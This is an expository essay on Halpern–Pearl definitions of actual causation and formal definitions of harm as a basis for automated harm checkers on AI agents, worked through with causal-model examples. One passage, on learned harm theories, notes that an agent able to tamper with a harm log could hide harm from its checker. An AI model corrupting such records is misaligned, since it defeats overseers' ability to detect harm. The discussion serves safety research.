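# Formal definitions of causation as a basis for harm constraints that a machine can check

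## Causal models and what a harm constraint would have to check

A formal definition of causation is a mathematical rule for deciding whether one thing caused another. Questions of harm concern *actual causation*, which is whether a particular event caused a particular outcome. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) contrasts the general claim that smoking causes lung cancer with the claim of actual causation that David's thirty years of heavy smoking gave him cancer last year. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern (Cornell) and Judea Pearl (UCLA) wrote the best-developed definitions of actual causation, in several versions since 2001.

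Doctors and courts have long applied rules against causing harm without an agreed definition of harm. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes him but keeps the notion and defines it formally, partly because regulators keep writing the word into law (the proposal for the EU's AI Act contained over 25 references to "harm" or "harmful") and because, it argues, autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm to guide them. That last point is weaker now that language models can give sensible opinions about harm in ordinary English. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) even allows for a language model as the source of a harm specification, though perhaps an unreliable one. But an opinion is hard to audit.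 When a program enforces a rule, it helps a great deal if a second program must reach the same verdict from the same inputs.

### A ward without power

Take a hospital with a backup generator. An agent, which could be a technician or a piece of building-management software, switches the generator off. That night a storm cuts the mains, and a ward loses power. Three variables describe the story, each with the value 0 or 1:

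- A = 1 if the agent switches the generator off
- S = 1 if the storm cuts the mains
- P = 1 if the ward loses power

One rule connects them: P = min(A, S). The ward goes dark only if both things happen.

That rule is a *structural equation*. It sets the value of one variable from the values of others, and it still holds when somebody changes those others. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, treat each equation as a separate mechanism in the world, which outside action can alter without disturbing the rest. The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, so influence runs in one direction only. Leaving the generator on keeps the ward's lights on, but wheeling in a battery, which forces P to 0, neither turns on the generator nor stops the storm.

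A, S and P are *endogenous* variables, which means the model's equations determine their values. The model takes the values of *exogenous* variables as given. This example needs only one exogenous variable, U, which represents whatever caused the agent's action and the weather. Its value is a pair (i, j), and the equations set A = i and S = j. A *context* is an assignment of values to all the exogenous variables, and the night in question is the context (1, 1). If no variable influences itself, directly or through other variables, the equations have exactly one solution in each context. Starting from U = (1, 1), they give A = 1 and S = 1, so P = min(1, 1) = 1.

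An *intervention* sets a variable to a value by force and overrides its equation. If M is the model, M with A ← 0 is the same model except that the equation A = i gives way to A = 0. The standard notation for a claim about what would follow is

(M, u) ⊨ [A ← 0](P = 0)

which reads: in model M and context u, if something had set A to 0, P would have been 0. Written out in full, M consists of the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, the range of possible values for each, and the equations.

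The model has no variables for many relevant facts, such as the generator having fuel and the ward having no batteries of its own. Those two facts are built into the equation for P. Halpern and Pearl discuss the same issue using oxygen and a forest fire. Under their definitions, only endogenous variables can be causes, so oxygen is not a cause of the fire if the modeller leaves it out or makes it exogenous. Someone studying fires on Mount Everest would want oxygen in the model. Similarly, the agent's action can be a cause of the blackout only if A is endogenous.

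*Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2011) argues that causal models are less a matter of opinion than they may seem. Once someone has picked the variables, the world determines which equations are right, because an equation is a claim about what interventions would do. People can in principle test that claim, for example by cutting the mains during a drill with the generator off and seeing whether the ward goes dark. But no set of variables is uniquely correct, and two reasonable people can choose differently and get different causes. Halpern and Pearl call this a feature, since it moves the argument to the proper question, which of two models better represents the situation. That is a fair description of a courtroom, where each side attacks the other's model, but it is less reassuring when a program holds one model and nobody is there to object.

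### The but-for test and the two-cause fire

The simplest test of actual causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the supposed cause. Halpern and Hitchcock describe this "but-for" test as perhaps the most widely used in tort cases. In Halpern's formal version, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome in (M, u) if both actually occurred and the outcome would not have occurred had X been set to some other value x′.

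On the night of the storm, the generator being off and the storm both pass the but-for test. Setting A to 0 and leaving everything else alone gives P = min(0, 1) = 0, and setting only S to 0 gives P = min(1, 0) = 0. The blackout therefore has two but-for causes, so an agent that blames the storm is telling the truth but hasn't cleared itself. The test doesn't divide causation into shares, and finding one cause doesn't rule out another.

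In the forest example, lightning strikes (L = 1) and an arsonist drops a lit match (ML = 1). Either would have been enough to burn the forest down, so F = max(L, ML). Without the match, F = max(1, 0) = 1, and without the lightning, F = max(0, 1) = 1, so neither is a but-for cause of the fire.

| What changes | Ward dark, P = min(A, S) | Forest burnt, F = max(L, ML) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
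| A ← 0, or L ← 0 | 0 | 1 |
| S ← 0, or ML ← 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both ← 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a lit match and a lightning bolt strike a forest at the same time, and either alone would have burnt it down. Under the but-for test, neither counts as a cause of the fire, because the other would have started it anyway. Hardly anyone accepts that result. Halpern and Pearl's remedy, roughly, is to ask the but-for question again while holding other variables at chosen values. If there is no match, for example, the forest burns only if lightning strikes, so the lightning counts as a cause. Most of the difficulty in their definitions is in specifying which values one may hold fixed.

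### The form of the check

A program called the checker can enforce a harm constraint. The checker takes a causal model, a context or a probability over contexts, and a proposed action, and it forbids the action if the probability that it causes harm exceeds a threshold. Bengio and colleagues call this kind of checker a *guardrail*. Theirs rejects an action when its estimated probability of harm in the current situation is above a number C. It relies on a world model, a specification of what counts as unacceptable, and a verifier that does the comparison.

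The probability can cover two sorts of ignorance. Halpern and Hitchcock's illustration is a patient with cancer: one may doubt whether smoking causes cancer, which is doubt about the equations, and one may doubt whether this patient smoked, which is doubt about the context. Spread a probability over models and contexts together and it makes sense to speak of the chance that one event causes another. For an action a, then, the rule is:

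forbid a if Pr{ (M, u) : a causes harm in (M, u) } > C

Suppose C is 1% and the forecast gives a 5% chance that a storm cuts the mains tonight. If the agent switches the generator off, the context will be (1, 1) with probability 0.05 and (1, 0) with probability 0.95. The ward goes dark only in (1, 1), and there the agent's action is a cause. Since 0.05 exceeds 0.01, the checker forbids the action. It would allow the action if the chance of such a storm were 0.1%.

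The same calculation shows how the flaw in the but-for test could lead a checker to permit harm. Suppose lightning has a 99.5% chance of burning the forest tonight, and an agent proposes to drop a match. The match is a but-for cause only if lightning would not have burned the forest anyway, which has a probability of 0.5%. That is under the threshold, so a checker built on the but-for test permits the arson. The checker becomes more lenient as its estimate of the chance that the forest will burn anyway rises.

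A constraint that forbids actions likely to end in a bad state fails when the agent cannot prevent that state. Bengio and colleagues' setup allows such a constraint, since it requires only that harm be some yes-or-no event H, and in one of their illustrations the probability of harm is just the probability of arriving in a harmful state. Suppose the generator has already failed and the storm is certain, so the ward will go dark whatever the agent does. Every option is then over the threshold, including doing nothing. In the game on which Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails, play stops when the guardrail rejects every action, but a hospital cannot stop. To separate an agent that darkens a ward from one that is only on duty when it goes dark, H has to mean something like "the agent's action caused the harm".

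The game shows that a threshold on the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over many actions. An agent pulls one of ten levers up to 25 times for a reward, and the machine explodes if a single pull pays more than a set amount. One guardrail knew the true probability of an explosion for each lever. It kept explosions close to zero when the threshold C was small enough, but they were frequent when C was 0.1, because 25 pulls at a 10% risk each give about a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

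### What someone has to supply

The checker can only calculate. Before it starts, somebody has to provide at least this much:

1. The variables, and which of them are endogenous. In the ward these are A, S, P and the background variable U.
2. The range of each variable. A has two values here. If the agent could also have switched the generator off and warned the ward, A needs a third, and the checker cannot compare the actual choice with an option that is not in the range.
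3. The equations, with probabilities over contexts if the check comes before the act.
4. A measure of wellbeing. Beckers and colleagues attach to each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A lit ward might get 1 and a dark one 0.2.
5. A default, the standard against which an outcome counts as bad.

The choice of default is easy to overlook, but it strongly affects what counts as harm. For Beckers and colleagues, the default is a level of wellbeing, and an outcome can count as harm only if it falls below that level. If the default is 1, because patients are entitled to electricity, a dark ward falls below it. If the default is 0.2, perhaps because the ward is empty and nobody expects it to have power, the same blackout with the same causes harms no one. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) instead uses a default action, such as leaving the generator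 alone, and compares what the agent did with that. Someone must also choose the threshold C.

Bengio and colleagues hope to save developers some of this work. A system that learns its own theories of the world from data, including data about harm, would not need a handwritten constraint, though they leave how to generate the harm data to future work. They also describe a difficulty with this approach. Suppose that on one theory H = 1 when harm has occurred, and on a rival theory H = 1 when the log records harm. While the log is accurate, both theories predict the same observations, so no amount of data favours either. Once the log is wrong, the data favour the theory about the log. An agent that can tamper with the log can therefore hide harm from the checker.

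### After the event and before it

Halpern and Pearl's definition is retrospective. It is meant for cases where the relevant facts and context are known and the question is which events caused the outcome. They contrast this with a prospective notion, whether one variable could cause changes in another. A constraint on an agent has to work prospectively, because it applies to actions the agent has not yet taken. Richens and colleagues make a similar distinction for harm, separating whether and how much an agent's actions caused harm from how much harm to expect from an action before taking it.

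The constraint and the backward-looking verdict can disagree about the same act without either being wrong. If the agent switches the generator off on the night with the 5% forecast and the storm turns away, the ward keeps its power and there is no blackout to have caused. The constraint was still right to forbid the act, given what anyone could have known. If instead the forecast is 0.1% and the storm arrives, the agent did cause the blackout, even though the checker allowed the act. An agent that never breaks its constraint will therefore still cause harm sometimes, and someone who wants to hold it or its maker responsible also needs the backward-looking verdict.

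### Four positions

Researchers have proposed four ways to make "do not cause harm" fit this outline, or to do without it. Beckers and colleagues hold that an action harms a person when it is an actual cause of an outcome below that person's default utility and some alternative would have led to a better outcome. Richens and colleagues measure harm as how much worse off a person is than they would have been under a default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, train the agent so that it has nothing to gain by working through "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. They do this instead of judging whether harm occurred. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, propose calling a treatment harmful when its expected utility is lower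 than the standard treatment's, instead of comparing the outcome with what would have happened to the same individual. Their approach has precedents in work by Sarvet and Stensrud and by Dawid and Senn.

All four rely on causal notions, and all four compare the agent's action with something else it might have done or some level it should have reached. They differ in what that baseline is and who sets it. They also differ in the evidence they require. A randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed under each treatment, but nobody observes the same patient both treated and untreated, so trial data are not enough for a definition that compares a person's outcome with the one that person would otherwise have had. The amount of computation varies, as does the amount of modelling someone must finish before the computation can start. When harm is judged from a causal model, it matters who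 writes the model, especially if the writer is the agent being checked.

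## The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation

Rerunning the but-for test in altered circumstances gives the right answer for the two-cause fire, but if any alteration is allowed, anything passes as a cause. Halpern and Pearl make this point using the philosopher Stephen Yablo's test, which asks whether an outcome depends on an event while some fact about the world is held fixed. Suppose a nurse wore blue shoes on the night the ward went dark. Then it is true of that night that the ward was dark if and only if the nurse wore blue shoes. If we hold that fact fixed and change the shoes, the lights come on, so under this test the shoes caused the blackout.

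Yablo requires the fixed fact to be "natural," which is hard to write into a program. Halpern and Pearl instead allow only settings of the model's own variables, such as S = 0, and not facts that relate one variable to another. This rules out the shoes example. It doesn't settle which variables one may set or to what values, and the definition has changed twice on this point. The *original* version dates from 2001 and the *updated* version from 2005. Halpern alone wrote the *modified* version in 2015.

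### The three conditions

All three versions have the same frame. Let X stand for one variable or several, x for the values they actually had, and φ for the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in model M and context u if three conditions hold:

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- AC2: the outcome passes an extended but-for test, which differs from version to version.
- AC3: no smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

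AC1 and AC3 are straightforward, and the difficulties are all in AC2. AC1 requires that the cause and the outcome both happened, so an agent that left the generator running cannot have caused a blackout by switching it off. AC3 requires that the cause include nothing unnecessary. If someone dropped a match and sneezed, and dropping the match caused a fire, then the drop and the sneeze together would also pass AC1 and AC2. AC3 excludes the sneeze.

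### The original test

The original AC2, from the 2001 conference paper by Halpern and Pearl, starts by dividing the endogenous variables into two groups, Z and W. Z contains X and, roughly, whatever lies on the route from X to the outcome. W contains the variables off to the side. The condition holds if there is some such division, some other values x′ for X and some values w for W that satisfy both of these:

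(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset Z′ of Z

Here z* means the values that the variables in Z′ actually had, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not happen. Part (a) is the but-for test in altered circumstances, where W may take any values, including ones it never had. Part (b) requires that, in the same altered circumstances, X at its actual value still produces the outcome, even when any of the variables along the route return to their actual values.

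We can test whether the lightning is a cause in the two-cause fire by putting the match in W and setting it to 0. There is then no fire without lightning, so (a) holds, and there is a fire with lightning, so (b) holds. The lightning is therefore a cause. The match is a cause by the same argument with the two swapped, so both count as causes under this definition, though not under the but-for test.

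### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Part (b) matters most in cases of *preemption*, where one potential cause produces the effect before another can. The standard example comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Almost everyone says that Suzy's throw broke the bottle and Billy's did not, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it if hers had not.

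The obvious model has three variables, ST (Suzy throws), BT (Billy throws) and BS (the bottle shatters), with BS = max(ST, BT). It has the same structure as the forest fire model. Both throws count as causes, and no definition could distinguish them here because the model is symmetric in ST and BT. The same model also describes a case in which both rocks strike at the same instant, where it is reasonable to call both throws causes.

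One way out is to give BS three values: unbroken, broken by Suzy's rock and broken by Billy's rock. Halpern and Pearl remark that this borders on cheating, since the modeller has to know the cause already to assign the value. They prefer to add two variables for events that a witness could have seen. SH = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and BH = 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is intact. The equations become:

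- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In the actual case, both throw, so ST = BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

Suzy's throw fails the plain but-for test, because without it SH = 0, BH = 1 and the bottle still breaks. It is a cause under the Halpern–Pearl definition, as we can see by putting BT in W and setting it to 0. If Suzy doesn't throw either, nothing hits the bottle, so (a) holds. If she does throw, her rock breaks the bottle, even when any of the other variables are returned to their actual values, so (b) holds too.

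Now try the same manoeuvre for Billy, with ST in W and set to 0.

| Situation tested | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (a) Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) Only Billy throws, and BH returns to its actual value | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row excludes Billy's throw as a cause. His rock did not hit the bottle, so BH was actually 0, and once BH is set back to 0 his throw no longer breaks the bottle. Other ways of dividing the variables fail for the same reason. Billy's throw can affect the bottle only through BH, so BH has to be in Z. The bottle can depend on his throw only if Suzy's rock doesn't hit it, so SH has to be 0. But condition (b) then requires the bottle to break when SH and BH are both 0, and it doesn't.

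Halpern and Pearl also give a model with no variables for whose rock hit, which answers the objection that SH and BH build the answer into the model, as the three-valued bottle did. The same two equations apply at each moment. The bottle is hit if someone throws at that moment and it is not yet broken, and it is broken if it was already broken or is hit at that moment. Suzy throws at the first moment and Billy at the second. For the final state of the bottle to depend on Billy's throw, the bottle has to be intact after the first moment, which it actually is not. Returning "hit at the second moment" to its actual value, 0, then leaves the bottle whole even though Billy throws, so Billy's throw is again not a cause. The only difference between Suzy and Billy in this model is that she throws earlier.

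Halpern and Pearl conclude from the example that, if someone wants to show that one event rather than another was the cause, the model must contain a variable whose value would have been different had the other been the cause. Lawyers do the same when they show that one gunman and not the other killed the victim by producing evidence such as the side on which the bullet entered.

### The gun that nobody fired

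Hopkins and Pearl soon found a case that the original definition gets clearly wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. With D for death, D = max(min(A, B), C). Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of death, even though B never fired the gun and C killed the prisoner.

Under the original version, A's loading of the gun is a cause of death. If we put B and C in W and set B to 1 and C to 0, then B shoots and C does not. The prisoner then dies if A loaded the gun and lives if A did not, so (a) and (b) both hold. But B did not actually shoot. The alteration was meant to remove something that masked A's influence, such as C's shot, but this one also added B's shot, without which A had no influence to mask.

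The updated version closes the gap by making part (b) more demanding:

(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

The outcome must now hold even when only some of the variables in W take their altered values and the rest follow their equations. In A's case, if only C takes its altered value, C does not shoot, and B, left to himself, doesn't shoot either, so D = max(min(1, 0), 0) = 0. The prisoner lives although A loaded the gun, so (b) fails and A's act is no longer a cause. The verdicts on Suzy and Billy do not change, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not Billy throws, and the step that excluded Billy still applies.

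### Freezing what actually happened

Both of these versions let W take values it never had and then rely on part (b) to catch the abuses. Halpern's modified version takes away the freedom instead. His reason is that when people argue for Suzy over Billy, they point to what happened: her rock hit and his did not. So the test may hold variables only at the values they actually had. With w* for those values, AC2 shrinks to one line:

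(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ

Part (b) isn't needed any more. If X and W both have their actual values, then nothing has changed and the outcome occurs anyway.

Suzy's throw is a cause because, with BH frozen at its actual value of 0, removing her throw gives SH = 0 and BS = max(0, 0) = 0, so the bottle survives. Billy's throw is not a cause because the bottle still breaks without it, when Suzy's rock hits. Freezing more variables at their actual values doesn't change this, since her rock hits in the actual situation too. The modified version excludes Billy almost immediately, without the search through possible divisions of the variables that the old versions required. It excludes A as a cause of the prisoner's death just as easily, because C shoots whether or not C's action is frozen, so the prisoner dies with or without A.

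Suzy's throw counts as a cause because of a strange situation, though, in which Billy throws a rock accurately at an intact bottle and somehow doesn't hit it. In some other examples, relying on such strange situations leads all three versions to verdicts that few people accept, and fixing those verdicts requires ranking situations by how normal they are.

Halpern and Pearl's two joint papers both note that part (b) would hold automatically if variables could be frozen only at their actual values. Both reject this restriction, arguing that it would miss genuine causes. Their example is a forest fire with two arsonists, where the fire depends on each match only if we suppose the other is absent. Halpern's later definition adopts the restriction even though it misses such causes, and this matters for constraints on agents.

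| Version | Values W may take in the test | Additional requirement | Billy's throw | Loading the unfired gun | Lightning in the two-cause fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2001) | Any | The outcome survives the whole alteration of W | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Updated (2005) | Any | The outcome survives every partial alteration of W | Not a cause | Not a cause | Cause |
| Modified (2015) | Actual values only | None | Not a cause | Not a cause | Part of a cause |

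### Where the versions agree

Halpern proves that if a single event is a but-for cause of an outcome, it is a cause under all three versions. The proof takes W to be empty, so part (a) becomes the ordinary but-for test and part (b) holds trivially, because setting X to the value it already has changes nothing. So the agent that switched off the generator before the storm is a cause of the dark ward whichever version the checker uses. The versions can differ only on events that fail the but-for test, and Halpern calls but-for causes arguably the most common kind.

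Halpern also shows that any event that is part of a cause under the modified version is a cause by itself under the original and updated versions. The modified version is therefore the strictest.

Suppose several events together form a cause under the modified version. To show that any one of them is a cause under the older versions, we can use an alteration that changes all the other events in the group and keeps frozen any variables that the modified test froze. Undoing the chosen event as well makes the outcome disappear, which gives part (a). If the outcome also disappeared with the chosen event left in place, changing the other events would have been enough to remove it, and the group would violate AC3. The same reasoning covers the partial alterations and restored values that part (b) demands, since any failure there would reveal a smaller group that is enough to remove the outcome.

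The modified version demotes some of the older versions' causes to parts of causes, and it excludes others entirely. In an example from Brad Weslake, a lamp has three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1, and the lamp is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. Intuitively, the lamp is on because B and C match, and A is irrelevant. The older versions still count A as a cause, because if B were at 1, A's position would decide whether the lamp is on. The modified version doesn't allow B to be set to 1, because B was never at 1, so A is neither a cause nor part of one.

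With the same model and threshold, a checker that uses either older version of the Halpern–Pearl definition forbids every action that the modified version would forbid, and sometimes more. The modified version is also easier to compute.

### An action that is only part of a cause

Under the modified definition, the lightning alone is not a cause in the two-cause fire. Without it, the match still burns the forest, whether or not ML is held at its actual value of 1. The same argument rules out the match alone. Removing both prevents the fire, but removing either one alone does not, so AC3 is satisfied and the cause is the pair L = 1 and ML = 1. Halpern calls each member of such a group *part of a cause*.

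He counts this as an advantage in one respect. The older versions call the lightning a cause whether the fire needed both events or only one of them. The modified version distinguishes these: each event is a cause if the fire needed both, and only part of a cause if either would have been enough. He grants that calling each event a cause outright is arguably a merit of the older versions. He also observes that what people call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. (Adding variables for how the fire came about can turn the parts back into causes.)

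Groups of this kind could already be causes under the updated version, before the modified one. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 paper reports a proof that every cause under their definition is a single event. This result holds for the original version, but Halpern later showed that it fails for the updated one.

The distinction causes problems in a constraint on one agent, though not in a post-mortem, where an investigator can name both events. In the earlier example, an agent proposes to drop a match when lightning will almost certainly burn the forest anyway. If the checker tests only whether dropping the match would be a cause of the fire under the modified version, it permits the arson, as the but-for checker did. If it also tests whether dropping the match would be part of a cause, it forbids the act, because the match is a cause or part of one in every case.

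The mistake is worse with two agents. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die. If 50 kg is enough to kill them, either company's waste would have done so alone, so under the modified definition neither company's dumping is a cause by itself, but the two together are. Suppose each company let a program with its own checker decide whether to dump, and each checker took the other company's dumping as given and looked only for single causes. Both checkers would approve, and the fish would die. A harm constraint based on the modified definition should therefore cover parts of causes.

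That reading also has a drawback, because an agent can easily be part of a cause. When a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, any eight of her supporters together form a cause of the win, since the result would flip if all eight switched. So each of the 17 is part of a cause. An agent whose contribution to a large harm is tiny and redundant would be in the same position as one of those voters, so a constraint that forbids being part of a cause treats it like the arsonist. Halpern points to separate measures, *degree of responsibility* and *degree of blame*, for grading such contributions.

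Suppose instead that it takes 80 kg to kill the fish. Company A's 100 kg is now a but-for cause, because B's 60 kg alone would not have killed them. Under the modified version, Company B is neither a cause nor part of one, since the fish die whatever B does. Under the older versions, B is a cause if A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg, but not if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg. Halpern notes that the law would typically treat B as a contributing cause, and he doubts that this should depend on what A might have dumped.

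The difficulty shrinks if the check happens before B acts, when B does not know how much A will dump. If A dumps 30 kg, B's 60 kg brings the total to 90, and B is a but-for cause of the deaths. A checker with a 1% threshold that gives such a case a 5% probability forbids B from dumping under any of the three versions. The probability over contexts can therefore settle the case when the definition alone cannot, but not when B is nearly certain that A has already dumped enough to cause the deaths.

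### The case for the approach, and its limits

One objection is that the definitions are circular because they use a causal model to explain causes. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations describe what would follow from any intervention, regardless of what actually happened. For example, F = max(L, ML) is true of a forest that has never burnt. The definitions combine this general knowledge with the facts of one occasion to determine what caused what on that occasion.

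Proponents of the approach say its main advantage is that people who disagree about a cause have to state and defend their models. Halpern and Pearl attribute much of the philosophical dispute about causation to skipping this step. In a case from Bas van Fraassen, a major and a sergeant both shout "Charge!" and a corporal charges. Jonathan Schaffer and David Lewis hold that only the major caused the charge, because his order trumps the sergeant's. Halpern and Pearl reply that the story leaves out how the corporal decides what to do.

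- If he follows the major when the major speaks and otherwise the sergeant, in a single step, then both orders are causes under the updated version.
- If he first notices that the major has spoken and then shuts the sergeant out, the model needs a variable for the sergeant's *effective* order, and only the major's order is a cause.
- If he checks for a conflict and, finding none, attends to the sergeant, who perhaps has the clearer accent, then the sergeant's order is the cause.

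Turning the quarrel over the word "cause" into a question about the corporal is progress, but it does not provide a method for settling the matter. The first two corporals respond identically to every combination of orders, so nobody could tell them apart by watching them obey. The verdict also depends on the version of the definition, so two parties could agree on every equation and still disagree about who caused the charge. Under the modified version, the major's order is the only cause of the charge even with the single-step corporal, because he would have retreated if the major had told him to, whatever the sergeant shouted.

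No theorem will settle which version to use. Halpern writes that ideally he would prove one of the definitions right, but he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. He thinks the best one can do is show that a definition is useful. In their joint papers, he and Pearl concede the same point and propose judging a definition by its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples. The updated version passed that test until people found new examples that it handled badly, and Halpern ends his 2015 paper by saying he expects the search to continue.

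In *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's 2016 book of the same name, the philosophers Rosenberg and Glymour describe the aim of such theories as guidance that people can agree to apply in technology, law and everyday life. They do not ask for unanimity on every case, but they do ask that a theory give unambiguous answers in the cases it was built for and not violate the most basic judgements connecting causation with responsibility. A harm constraint needs at least that much, because a checker will apply its definition to situations that nobody has yet used as examples.

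## Harm as causing an outcome worse than a default

The Halpern–Pearl definitions can show that an agent caused a blackout, but not that the blackout was bad for anyone. To define harm, Beckers and colleagues add a utility for each outcome and a default utility, d.

In 2016, the philosopher Thomas Bontly proposed an account close to that of Beckers and colleagues. He held that an event harms someone if that event, rather than some contrasting event, causes one state of affairs rather than another, and the person is worse off in the first. Beckers and colleagues replace his states of affairs with outcomes that have utilities, add the default, and formally define "causes", which Bontly and earlier writers had not done.

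### "This rather than that"

Asking whether switching off the generator harmed the patients leaves open what else the agent might have done. Beckers and colleagues therefore use *contrastive* causation, in which every causal claim names the alternative: X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than O = o′. Here O is a single variable for everything that matters to the person affected. The test is the one from Halpern's modified definition, with the alternative outcome filled in:

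(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*](O = o′), where o′ differs from o

As before, W may contain any variables, held at their actual values. An event is a cause in Halpern's sense exactly when some such contrast exists, so the contrastive form does not change which events count as causes. The contrast matters when there are three or more actions or outcomes, because an action can be worse than one alternative and better than another.

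Write v(o) for the utility of outcome o. The action X = x harms a person in (M, u) if there is an alternative action x′ that satisfies two conditions:

- H1: v(o) < d. The actual outcome is below the default.
- H2: X = x rather than X = x′ caused O = o rather than some O = o′, and v(o) < v(o′).

The action *strictly* harms the person if a further condition holds for the same x′:

- H3: v(o) ≤ v(o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from x′ with nothing held fixed.

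H2 and H3 concern the same alternative, but under H2 the checker may hold fixed facts about what actually happened, while under H3 it must determine what the alternative would have led to if the rest of the world had responded to it.

If the default is a lit ward, switching off the generator on the night of the storm meets all three conditions, because leaving it on would have kept the lights on whether or not the checker holds any other variables fixed.

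### The heart attack and the cannonball

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, the most widely discussed account of harm, an event harms someone if they would have been better off without it. In an example from Ben Bradley, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm.

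This case has the same structure as Suzy and Billy's rocks, with the heart attack in place of Suzy's throw. The cannonball did not kill Batman, and if the checker holds that fact fixed, he would have survived without the heart attack. The heart attack therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive. If the default is being alive, H1 and H2 hold. H3 also holds, because it requires only that the actual outcome be no better than the one that would have followed without the heart attack.

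Beckers and colleagues also describe a military drone above two camps, one of refugees and one of rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone cannot distinguish the camps, and it bombs the refugees. A checker built on the comparative account would find no harm, because the refugees would have died anyway, but the bombing counts as harm under H1 and H2.

However, the definition inherits the modified version's gap for redundant causes. Suppose the drone's bomb and the rebels' shells had landed at the same time, and either alone would have killed everyone. In a model with no finer detail, the bombing would be only part of a cause, and H2 would have to cover parts of causes to count it as harm.

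### Golf clubs and tips

H1 separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, and Batman's decision is a but-for cause of Robin not having them, so H2 holds. This counts as harm on the comparative account, which seems wrong. Beckers and colleagues set the default at Robin having no clubs, since nothing in the story entitles him to any. His utility then equals the default, and H1 requires it to be lower, so H1 fails.

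If Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought Robin clubs at the start of every season, then Robin having clubs is a more plausible default. Under that default, Batman harms Robin by keeping the clubs instead of giving them to him.

Whether withholding a tip harms a waiter also depends on the default. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default is receiving a tip, so a diner who considers leaving one but keeps the money harms the waiter. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, keeping the money does no harm. The equations and utilities can be the same in both cases, with only the default d differing.

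Whether an outcome counts as harm therefore depends heavily on the default, and Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for choosing it. They regard the resulting disagreement as a merit. People disagree about whether a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain harms that patient, and under the definition this is a disagreement about the default. They also imagine a hospital whose image-reading system is more accurate than human doctors overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares this with what a human would have found, while the hospital compares it only with what could have happened under the best available policy. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about the default.

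In a checker, though, whoever sets d settles that dispute in advance, perhaps without the patients learning about it. Richens and colleagues would specify a default action instead, and the two groups have criticised each other's choice.

### Why being below the default is not enough

A simpler definition would drop the comparison in H2 and define harm as causing an outcome worse than the default. Beckers and colleagues reject it because the default may be impossible to achieve. If surgery can give a patient only temporary relief, and the default is good health, a successful operation would harm the patient under this definition.

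Defining harm as causing an outcome worse than a default also gives the wrong result when the default is achievable. Barney has a painful disease and takes pill A on Monday. He skips pill B on Tuesday because he wrongly believes that A alone will cure him. A alone cures him partially (O = 1), both pills would have cured him completely (O = 2), and without A nothing would have helped (O = 0). Taking A caused an outcome worse than the default of a complete cure, but the only outcome it can be contrasted with is O = 0, which is worse still. H2 therefore fails, and taking A did not harm him. Under the same conditions, skipping B did harm him, because taking it would have given O = 2.

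H2 requires some better alternative, which need not be the most likely one. If the Joker sprays tear gas in one of Batman's eyes when he would otherwise have sprayed both, he still harms Batman, because he could have left Batman alone.

### The car and the safety fence

An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway and is on course to hit it in 8 seconds. The manufacturer's standard allows a driver 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the software does not alert Bob, the driver. Instead, it steers the car into the safety fence, which injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

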